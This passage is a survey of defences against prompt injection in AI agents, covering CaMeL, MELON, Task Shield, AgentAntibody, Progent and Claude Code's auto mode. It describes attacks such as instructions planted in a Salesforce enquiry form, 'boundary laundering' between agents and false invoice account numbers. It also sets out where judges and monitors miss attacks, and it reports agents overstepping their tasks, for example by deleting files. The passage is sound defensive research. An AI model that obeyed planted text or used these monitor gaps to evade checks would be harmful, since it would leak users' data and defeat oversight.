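On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the five models' task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. The loss therefore shrinks as models improve, but so does the benefit that a fixed benchmark can detect. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, and CaMeL stopped no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The reason to use it anyway is that it should also protect against attacks that are not in the benchmark.

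CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. The planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen, so someone has to document the format of each tool's output in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter or mark the text. Neelou and colleagues think that rebuilding an application to use CaMeL is often impractical.

A newer system, PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appears to reduce task completion far less. Immediately before each tool call runs, PACE traces whether untrusted data could have influenced it and separately checks whether the user's request authorises its effects. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, it lowered task completion by at most three percentage points.

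These results support the origin test less than they seem to. Li and colleagues tested a version that can restore a call after influence tracing has blocked it, so their proofs about the tracing don't fully apply to that version. When they removed components one at a time in 1,167 cases, they found that most of the security came from checking effects against the user's request.

### False data in a permitted action

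The case for judging inputs by origin assumes that a hijacking needs an instruction. Case C has none, and agents doing useful work are often open to similar attacks, because they exist largely to act on information that their users don't already have. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* compared injected instructions with false data on AgentDojo. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of the defences tested, while false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules.

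A defender can reply that the rules should differ for different details of the same call. When an agent sends a message, Costa and colleagues would require the choice of recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the text to come from a web search. An attacker could then corrupt the message but not redirect it. This is a good answer when the tainted details are harmless, but in the invoice task they are the account number and the amount.

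The remaining option is to have the user confirm each payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An agent that asks about every invoice also saves its user little work.

### Requests that hand over authority

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. *AutoDojo* calls such tasks "action-open", because the user names no action and defers to the text. A defence that ignores all outside instructions blocks these tasks along with the attacks. In AgentDojo's banking application, for example, several tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these, as its designers intended.

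Costa and colleagues counted the tasks in which the agent must see the data before it can choose its actions. These made up 43.8% of tasks in banking and 42.9% in Slack, but only 10% in travel and 5% in the office workspace. Such tasks are also a problem for CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of its failures to the planner committing to a program too early, when the need for another step becomes clear only after a tool has returned its result. In other failures, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for different dates, and the program continued regardless.

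The best reply is to let outside text affect only which option is chosen from a short list. FIDES can have a quarantined model classify an email as calling for a meeting, an out-of-office reply or a forwarded message, and then let the agent act on the result. An attacker can cause the wrong choice but can't add a fourth option. Similarly, in Case E, if the user has told the agent to follow suppliers' wishes about payment references, the planner can include a step that extracts the reference from the supplier's instruction as data and uses it only to fill in the payment's reference field.

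A strict origin test works only when someone can list the agent's possible actions beforehand. No one can do that for a request like "Complete the tasks on my to-do list", so the agent has to refuse or ask the user.

### Trusted sources that turn bad

A label records which channel a text came through, but an attacker can use a trusted channel. In the ForcedLeak flaw, which Noma disclosed, Salesforce wrongly trusted both the source of the instructions and the destination of the data. Salesforce customers can put a sales enquiry form on their website that anyone can fill in. Instructions planted in the form's description field stayed in the company's customer database until an employee asked the Agentforce agent to process the enquiry. The agent then answered the employee and sent customer data to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. O'Reilly reports that Noma's researchers had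 bought this domain for about five dollars.

Better labels would have dealt with the first half of this problem. The text was in an internal database, but a stranger had written it, and a label listing possible writers would have recorded that. The rule for consequential actions would then have prevented the agent from sending the data in response to that text.

The domain is a harder problem because its label was once correct. Taint tracking carries a label forward but cannot detect when the facts behind it have changed, so someone has to check regularly who owns each trusted address.

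Listing the writers doesn't help in case D either, since the thief uses a real colleague's account. CaMeL stops the planted instruction because it stops any instruction that isn't in the user's request. But if the company has marked the shared folder as trusted, a false account number in the same document would pass the payment rule.

### Labels that get lost

The strongest argument for defending agents by the origin of their inputs is that planted text cannot alter the record of where it came from. This holds only while software keeps that record attached to the text. Syed and colleagues point out that an agent's long-term memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. A note saved without its record of origin can therefore mislead the agent in later sessions.

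The same thing can happen when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent obtained the data from a database agent and correctly treated it as untrusted. It then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction planted in the database reached its planner, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is possible in any system of this type with more than one agent and an untrusted data source, if the agents can pass on results freely.

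Multi-CaMeL prevents laundering by splitting every request between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other contains labelled data, which the receiving planner cannot see. In the benchmark, every attack that had succeeded against ordinary CaMeL involved laundering, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. A similar split should work for memory if the software stores the labels with the notes.

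Some gaps remain even within one agent. Suppose a program sets a variable to "urgent" if an email contains a certain word and leaves it alone otherwise. The variable reveals something about the email, even if the program never copied any text. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind and can leave such a variable labelled as trusted. Multi-CaMeL inherits the fault. FIDES doesn't track these indirect influences, because Costa and colleagues think tracking them would forbid almost everything.

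Labels also disappear when data passes through a tool that doesn't support them. PACE partly compensates by searching each proposed call for known secrets, including in several encoded forms, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrased, translated or split-up secrets.

### When everything is tainted

If an agent works for long enough, careful tracking leaves it with hardly anything it may act on, because taint spreads whenever tainted data is combined with other data. In Costa and colleagues' test, the ordinary agent completed 93.3% of Slack tasks without taint checks and 20% with them.

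Hiding untrusted data in variables is the main remedy, and it works better with more capable models. With its checks on, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks using GPT-4o and 68% using OpenAI's o1. Many of the GPT-4o failures were plain mistakes. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and the list needlessly tainted the model's input.

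Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because the decision was based only on trusted data.

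Developers can also remove taint on purpose. For example, a company might mark a document as trusted once a classifier has found no injection in it. This lets the agent do tasks that the taint had blocked, but the guarantee then depends on the classifier, which, like the agent, is a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

All of these remedies depend on the agent acting through tools with separate fields, such as a recipient and an amount, so that software can check each field's label. A coding agent often writes free-form commands instead. *INFUSE* tested a simplified version of CaMeL's main idea on such an agent. This version derived permissions and data-flow rules from the user's request, and nothing the agent read later could change them. The attack success rate stayed almost unchanged.

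## Defending agents by checking actions against the user's task

PACE got most of its security from checking actions against the user's request, and some defences rely on the task alone. These defences check for a tool call that doesn't serve the request, a call the agent would have made even without the request, a change in the model's internal state, or a kind of action the user has rejected before.

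### A second model as judge

Task Shield, which Jia and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a second model to check the agent's messages and tool calls:

1. The second model extracts the instructions in the user's messages and stores them as a list of tasks.
2. It extracts the instructions in everything that follows, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the results. To avoid missing any, it also picks out implied instructions.
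3. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, Task Shield reports the instruction as misaligned and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. It also blocks misaligned tool calls.

Jia and colleagues chose scores over a yes-or-no verdict because useful steps are often indirect. If a user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it doesn't book one. The weakness is that an action passes if it contributes even slightly to any one task.

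The table shows results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, against the strongest of three standard attacks.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Task Shield | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40.4% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Travel | 11.4% | 1.4% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
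| Banking | 62.5% | 6.3% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Slack | 92.4% | 1.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Overall | 47.7% | 2.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |

The reduction in attacks is large, but the gains in task completion may be due to chance, since the agent tried each task once and the increase on travel tasks is only three out of 20. Jia and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, and task completion is an imperfect substitute because an agent can recover from a mistaken warning. They also do not report the cost per task, but they say the expense of querying the models limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

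Meta's judge, AlignmentCheck, is part of *LlamaFirewall*, an open-source security package released in April 2025 (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025). According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, a model compares the agent's whole run so far, including its written reasoning, with the user's stated objective. This can reveal an attack whose individual steps look harmless.

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If that rate applied to each tool call, an invoice agent making thirty calls a month would set off about three false alarms every four months. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), a secondhand account, reports an attack success rate of 2.9% with AlignmentCheck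 alone and says the full LlamaFirewall system lowered task completion to 42.7%.

Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in its products. Neelou and colleagues object that LlamaFirewall's successive model calls cause significant delays.

Newer judges are more specialised. *MAS-Guard* (October 2026) compares its defence with AlignmentCheck and two systems from 2026, ToolSafe and ACI-Sentinel. ToolSafe uses a dedicated model to rate the risk of tool calls, while ACI-Sentinel removes anything from the agent's final answer that is not directly relevant to the user's question.

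*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a judge's intervention as a false alarm when the action fits the user's request. It separately counts interventions in runs that completed the user's task, as a measure of the burden on users. The two counts can differ because an agent may complete the task and also take an action that doesn't fit the request.

### Running the agent without the request

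A hijacked agent follows the planted text, so it would probably do the same thing for any user. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this observation into a test. For a successful attack, they expect that

P(action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results)

where P is the probability that the agent takes the action. In an honest run, removing the request should change what the agent does.

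MELON checks this before each tool call runs:

1. It gives a second copy of the agent all the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. The neutral request is to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
2. It stores the tool calls that this copy proposes, without running them.
3. It compares the real agent's proposed calls with all the stored ones. If two are similar enough in meaning, it stops the agent.

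MELON keeps the stored calls because the real agent may finish the user's task before starting the planted one. It compares only the recipients of emails and only the recipient and amount of payments, so small differences in wording don't prevent a match. If the copy follows a planted instruction but the real agent ignores it, there is no match and the work continues.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four standard attacks. With GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 0.24%, but task completion without an attack also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised completion to 76.3%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%. MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls, though the second copy can run in parallel to limit the delay.

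MELON examines only tool calls. Of 66 successful attacks that it missed across three models, nearly three quarters worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. ACI-Sentinel's filter on the final answer comes closer to addressing these attacks, but a planted recommendation may well be relevant to the user's question and so pass the filter.

The false alarm rate was 9.28%, or nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. One user asked the agent to pay a car-rental bill, which gave an account to pay by bank transfer. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks, since the agent follows unverified instructions. That is fair for some of the tasks, such as doing everything on a list from a web page. But the user with the car-rental bill had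 named the bill and asked the agent to pay it, so that alarm wrongly indicated a hijacking.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version of MELON that averages the results of n different neutral requests. If θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity score for harmless actions, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

A matching formula gives an upper limit on the probability of a miss. With a threshold of 0.5, averages of 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for attacks, and 100 neutral requests, both limits are e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%.

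The formula assumes that the 100 results are independent and that attacks score above the threshold on average. The first assumption is doubtful because copies of one model reading the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. The second fails for an attack that contains no instruction, because the copies have nothing to follow. The guarantee would also require about 100 extra model calls at every step, but the version in the main experiments used only one neutral request.

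A later system, AttriGuard (2026), also looks for the cause of each tool call. MELON has since been tested on newer models, and the results appear below with AgentAntibody's.

### Cases B, C and E

| Case | Judge model | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| B: hidden order to email the customer list | Flag | Flag, if the agent obeys the order |
| C: fraudster's account number, no instruction | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
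| E: supplier's harmless request about the payment reference | Pass | Depends on the wording |

In case B, sending the customer list to a stranger doesn't help pay invoices, so a competent judge should flag it. MELON's second copy of the agent also reads the hidden instruction and proposes an email to the same address. Because this matches the real agent's call, MELON blocks the call.

In case C, the judge allows the payment because paying invoices is the task. Reading the whole run doesn't help the judge, since the account number came from the invoice, as the genuine number did in case A. MELON misses the fraud because the invoice contains no instruction, so the second copy writes a summary and proposes no payment.

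If the fraudster's invoice also said "please pay the following account", MELON would probably stop the payment. It would also stop an honest payment in case A if the supplier had used the same words, as it did with the car-rental bill. Whether a payment went through would therefore depend on a common phrase that doesn't show who owns the account.

In case E, the user has told the agent to follow suppliers' wishes about payment references, so the judge can see that using the supplier's format serves the user's request. MELON ignores the reference when it compares payments. But if the supplier writes "please pay 400 euros and quote this number", the second copy is likely to propose the same payment as the real agent, and that match would set off a false alarm.

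Both methods have trouble when users delegate more broadly. When a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", every item on the list serves the request, including one an intruder has added, so the judge may let the intruder's item through. MELON, by contrast, tends to flag the user's own items as well as the intruder's, because its second copy also follows the list.

### Reading a change of task inside the model

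Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for a change of task in the model's internal state, or activations. Their system, TaskTracker, records the activations after the model has read the user's request and again after it has read the outside text. A simple linear classifier then uses the difference between the two sets to decide whether the model has picked up a new task.

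To train the classifier, researchers paired questions with Wikipedia paragraphs and inserted an extra instruction into some of the paragraphs. The full dataset has more than 500,000 examples. They trained the classifier only on ordinary inserted instructions, such as trivia questions, then tested it on malicious ones. On six models, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.99, so the classifier scored a randomly chosen poisoned text higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time.

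That figure measures how well the classifier separates texts. It is not a false alarm rate, which depends on where the user sets the threshold, or an attack success rate, because the test used questions and paragraphs instead of agents with tools. The readout that *The Agent Knew* tested on agents had more modest results, and most of the successful attacks still got through. Although the two studies used different models and methods, a classifier that separates texts almost perfectly may still prevent far fewer attacks in practice than readers might expect.

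TaskTracker doesn't require retraining the main model, and its classifier takes little compute. But like that readout, it doesn't work with most rented models.

Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in outside text as a violation if the model takes it up, even a harmless one, because they judge an instruction by its source. TaskTracker therefore uses the model's behaviour to apply an origin test. It would probably flag the supplier's request in case E, even though the user has allowed it, and it has no instruction to detect in case C.

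### AgentAntibody and what users have rejected before

A judge can compare an action only with what the user has said. AgentAntibody, which Weng and colleagues presented in August 2026, tries to learn from experience what the user has not said. It keeps a library of "antibodies", which are written descriptions of the kinds of request that this user does not want the agent to carry out unchecked.

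A model first picks out every passage in the outside text that could influence the agent, harmless or not. It describes each passage by the action requested, how the passage presents the request, and the effect on the user's goal. Weng and colleagues call this description an epitope, after the part of an antigen that an antibody binds.

The model then compares the passage with the antibodies in the library and gives each of the three features a score from 0 to 1. The overall confidence is

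C = G × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

G is zero if any of the antibody's exceptions applies. Otherwise it is the share of the antibody's conditions that hold. If C reaches the antibody's threshold, the system applies the antibody's stored response, such as removing the passage, blocking one recipient or asking the user.

In Weng and colleagues' example of the outsider who requests a company report, the three scores are 1, 0.75 and 1. Both conditions hold, because the report is not public and the user has not authorised sending it outside the company. No exception applies, so G is 1 and C is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75. The agent finds the report but asks the user before sending it.

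If the user reports an attack that no antibody recognised, the system writes a new one for the library, and if the user reports a false alarm, it narrows the antibody responsible. Before saving a change, it removes names, addresses and other details so that the antibody also recognises similar requests.

Weng and colleagues tested this on nine agents with 80 attacks each. Four came from AgentDojo, three from AgentDyn and two from the team's own benchmark, LatentBoundaryBench, in which the harmful request fits the user's stated goal and uses the same tool as a legitimate one. The table gives averages over four inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DRIFT, a rival defence, plans the expected tool calls from the user's request and checks any departure from the plan. AgentAntibody started with an empty library.

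| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | DRIFT | MELON | AgentAntibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 37.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attack | 82.5% | 63.4% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success | 36.9% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed without attack | 62.8% | 13.9% | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | Attack success | 89.2% | 91.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
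| LatentBoundaryBench | Tasks completed without attack | 97.5% | 70.3% | 6.9% | 96.3% |

AgentAntibody's main advantage is that it leaves legitimate work almost intact. MELON stopped more attacks than AgentAntibody on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but on LatentBoundaryBench it also stopped nearly all the legitimate work, probably because the legitimate requests there arrive in outside messages too and MELON's second copy follows them.

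These comparisons favour AgentAntibody in one respect, since only it received feedback. For each agent, the benchmark reported up to ten successful attacks and ten false alarms. A real user's feedback would be less accurate, because they would miss some attacks and misjudge others. Weng and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attacker.

The defence learns from successful attacks, so some must succeed first. When the library started empty, an average of 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, and the cumulative rate fell to 6.1% after 80. By then the library held an average of only 2.44 antibodies. To prevent the early attacks from succeeding, Weng and colleagues also tried a "vaccine" of a few antibodies written in advance by volunteers who had not seen the attacks. With the vaccine, the cumulative rate after 80 attacks was 2.0%, but the agents completed fewer AgentDyn tasks. The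 defence's model calls cost $6.50 over the main experiments, or $7.80 with the vaccine, compared with $8.10 for MELON.

AgentAntibody could also catch case C. One of the test agents makes payments, and software checks whether the recipient appears in the user's payment history and gives the agent the result. An antibody that requires the user to confirm new recipients would stop the payment to the fraudster. It would also delay a payment to a real supplier's new account, but only until the user confirmed it.

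### What the immune analogy adds

The immune system recognises a small part of a microbe, remembers it and responds more effectively the next time. AgentAntibody is designed to do the same, and Weng and colleagues tested some parts of this design by removing them, using GPT-4o-mini. When the library stored the exact text of past attacks instead of general descriptions, attack success on LatentBoundaryBench rose from 2.5% to 100%. When the system abandoned the whole task after a match, the completion rate for users' tasks under attack fell from 99.0% to 21.0%.

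These results show that general descriptions and limited responses are useful, but neither depends on immunology. Without the biological names, AgentAntibody is a list of rules with conditions, exceptions and responses, which a language model applies and revises after feedback. For the payment cases, a fixed rule to ask before paying anyone new might give much of the same protection without any learning, since it could use the same payment history. Learning is more useful where users differ, or where they don't think of a rule until something goes wrong.

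The analogy also leaves out much of the biology, including negative selection, because AgentAntibody generates nothing at random. It writes a new antibody only after the user has confirmed an attack, which is closer to Matzinger's emphasis on damage than to Burnet's on foreignness. Relying on the user's reports also brings back the risk of forged reports, which Hofmeyr and Forrest had worried about with LISYS. AgentAntibody checks that each change is consistent with the report, but it can't verify that the report is true.

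### Is an agent's behaviour harder to forge than data?

The case for judging behaviour assumed that attackers can fake data more easily than actions. This was plausible for the programs that Forrest's group monitored, because their normal behaviour was so regular. An agent's tasks vary much more than a mail server's. The tasks in AgentDyn average 7.1 steps across about three applications, and the agent often has to change its plan after reading something. With DRIFT, which holds agents close to an expected plan, agents completed 13.9% of these tasks, compared with 62.8% without it.

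A developer can allow more variation by specifying only the limits of normal behaviour. Neelou and colleagues propose "behaviour certificates", in which the developer declares the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and software enforces the list. Planted text can't change the certificate. But the invoice agent's certificate would have to include payments and email, so it would permit the harmful actions in cases B and C unless it also restricted the recipients.

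The fraudster in case C doesn't even have to imitate normal behaviour, because the agent itself takes its usual steps with a false number.

Vague requests make forgery easier still, since many different actions can serve them. On LatentBoundaryBench, where the harmful actions fit the stated goal, DRIFT did no better than no defence, and attacks against it succeeded 91.7% of the time. Weng and colleagues also cite ASPI, a benchmark on which an agent's resistance to attack on fully specified tasks did not carry over to underspecified ones.

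The judge is another weak point, because text planted to mislead the agent can also mislead the judge. Task Shield's judge reads tool results, and AlignmentCheck's reads the whole run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might exploit this. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified errors by judge models as one of six root causes of failure in such defences. Attacks aimed at this weakness succeeded nearly five times as often against some of these defences.

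A defender can reply that the developer could show the judge only the user's request and the proposed action. Planted text could then reach the judge only through the details of the action, such as the body of an email, and the developer could withhold some of those too.

Without the tool results, the judge can't determine why the agent chose an action. If the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks" and the agent proposes to pay an electricity bill, the judge can't check whether the bill is on the list. It must either approve any plausible errand or refuse legitimate ones. Jia and colleagues therefore gave their judge the tool results.

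Tool filtering, an older defence, gives a rough idea of the loss. A model reads the request and chooses which tools the agent may use before the agent sees any data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, filtering lowered average attack success from 16.1% to 2.3%, but also lowered task completion from 80.4% to 66.0%. With o3-mini, the filter removed so many tools that the agent completed only 4.1% of its tasks. A judge that sees each proposed action has more information than the filter, so it should make fewer such mistakes, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

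The developer can restore some of the missing context from sources the attacker doesn't control. In case C, software could check the account number against the company's supplier register and give the judge only the result. The judge could then flag the payment without reading the invoice.

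## Defending agents by the harm an action could do

A harm test can look for damage after an action or estimate it beforehand. Agent defences mostly have to estimate it beforehand, because payments, deletions and disclosures are often irreversible, and all the damage may be done by the time any of it is visible.

### Damage discovered too late

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing users' files. Where a report made the outcome clear, 40% of the losses were permanent and another 29% took substantial work to repair. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware, typically when the harm was a silent theft of credentials. Public reports probably overstate the share of permanent losses, since people have less reason to report a loss they easily reversed.

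Of the harms a hijacked agent can do, data theft leaves the least evidence. When planted text has led an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. An audit of finished runs may still find the hijacking by other signs, in time to change stolen passwords. However, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such an audit counts hijackings identified afterwards, not actions prevented.

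Few systems can reverse what an agent has done outside its own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that undoing effects such as payments was rarer than any other kind of rollback. *NaSh* (2025) notes that an outside service may allow a reversal only for a limited time, reverse the action but not the charge for it, or allow no reversal at all.

### Ranking actions by whether someone can undo them

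Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

1. Someone recorded the complete earlier state.
2. The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Editing a private file that has a saved copy can meet all three conditions. Sending an email fails the third, even if the sender can delete the email afterwards.

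They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those that do something irreversible, such as disclosing information to outsiders. About 62% of the tools fell into the lowest class, but more than half of the others fell into the highest. The classification is partly subjective. When Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, he assigned a class to 148 tools, and only 75 of these matched the draft. Most of the other 73 were rated higher than in the draft.

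Waghmare and Sufi then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their guard asks for approval before any action that can't be fully undone. After the agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. To stop the 29 harmful actions, someone would still have had to refuse approval.

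### Limits on what a tool may do

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks every tool call against a list of rules about tools and their details. For example, a rule may allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow. Progent accepts a change automatically only if

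A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic-solving program checks this condition, so planted text cannot influence the check. A change that fails the check would allow something new and needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the experimenters approved every expansion automatically. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules were never updated, and zero when a person reviewed every expansion. But these results mostly support the task test, because the language model derived the restrictions from the user's request and the experimenters had deliberately forbidden nothing in advance.

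Progent also supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and these are closer to a harm test. For example, a company could forbid payments above $10,000, and no task-specific rule could override the ban.

Rules that adapt to the task can make case C worse. Suppose the rules allow payments to any account. After reading the fraudster's invoice, the model might restrict payments to the account on that invoice. Progent would accept this change automatically because it only removes permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

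### Human approval and its fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they appear to read plans more critically.

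In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one approval request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

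Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The plain-language descriptions, short session and high proportion of excessive actions probably helped.

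Another group in Yan's study first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They received fewer requests than the first group (an average of 10.9, compared with 18), but approved a larger share of the excessive actions they saw.

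So fatigue is not the only problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and recommends using it on fewer decisions, but Yan's participants did not become more careful when they had fewer to make. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information that the action does not contain. In case C, the request would show a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and an account number, so even an attentive user would probably approve it without checking the company's register.

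Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down and exploit their fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

### Automatic permission decisions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

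1. Calls that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without review.
2. For other calls, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags a call, the model reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.
4. If the model blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, a person takes over.

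The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This makes it harder for planted text, or the agent itself, to mislead the classifier.

| Test | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
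| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

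In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also tested it against 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's similar reviewer, which lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

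### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox restricts the files and network connections that an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only inside its workspace and has no network access by default. These limits reduced approval requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely within them.

A sandbox can also protect users from their own requests. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Neither an origin test nor a task test would have detected the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and outgoing data would have prevented it.

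Inside the boundary, an undo system can limit the damage. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also saves intermediate versions so that the agent can inspect and reverse the effects of a command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were intended, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted their users less.

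An undo system can't recall a leaked file, and restoring an old version can cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after someone else had edited it, they erased the later edits.

### Checks on data leaving the system

The usual outbound check compares the destination with an approved list. A listed address can change owners, as the expired domain in Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw showed, and even an address with the right owner can be unsafe. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that planted text could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the credentials of the user's own session.

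Other checks depend on both the data and where it is going. Before code leaves a project, Claude Code's classifier checks whether the data store receiving it is public, private or trusted. The Frontier Model Forum describes a check that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker could hide stolen data in a specially made address.

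### Decoys

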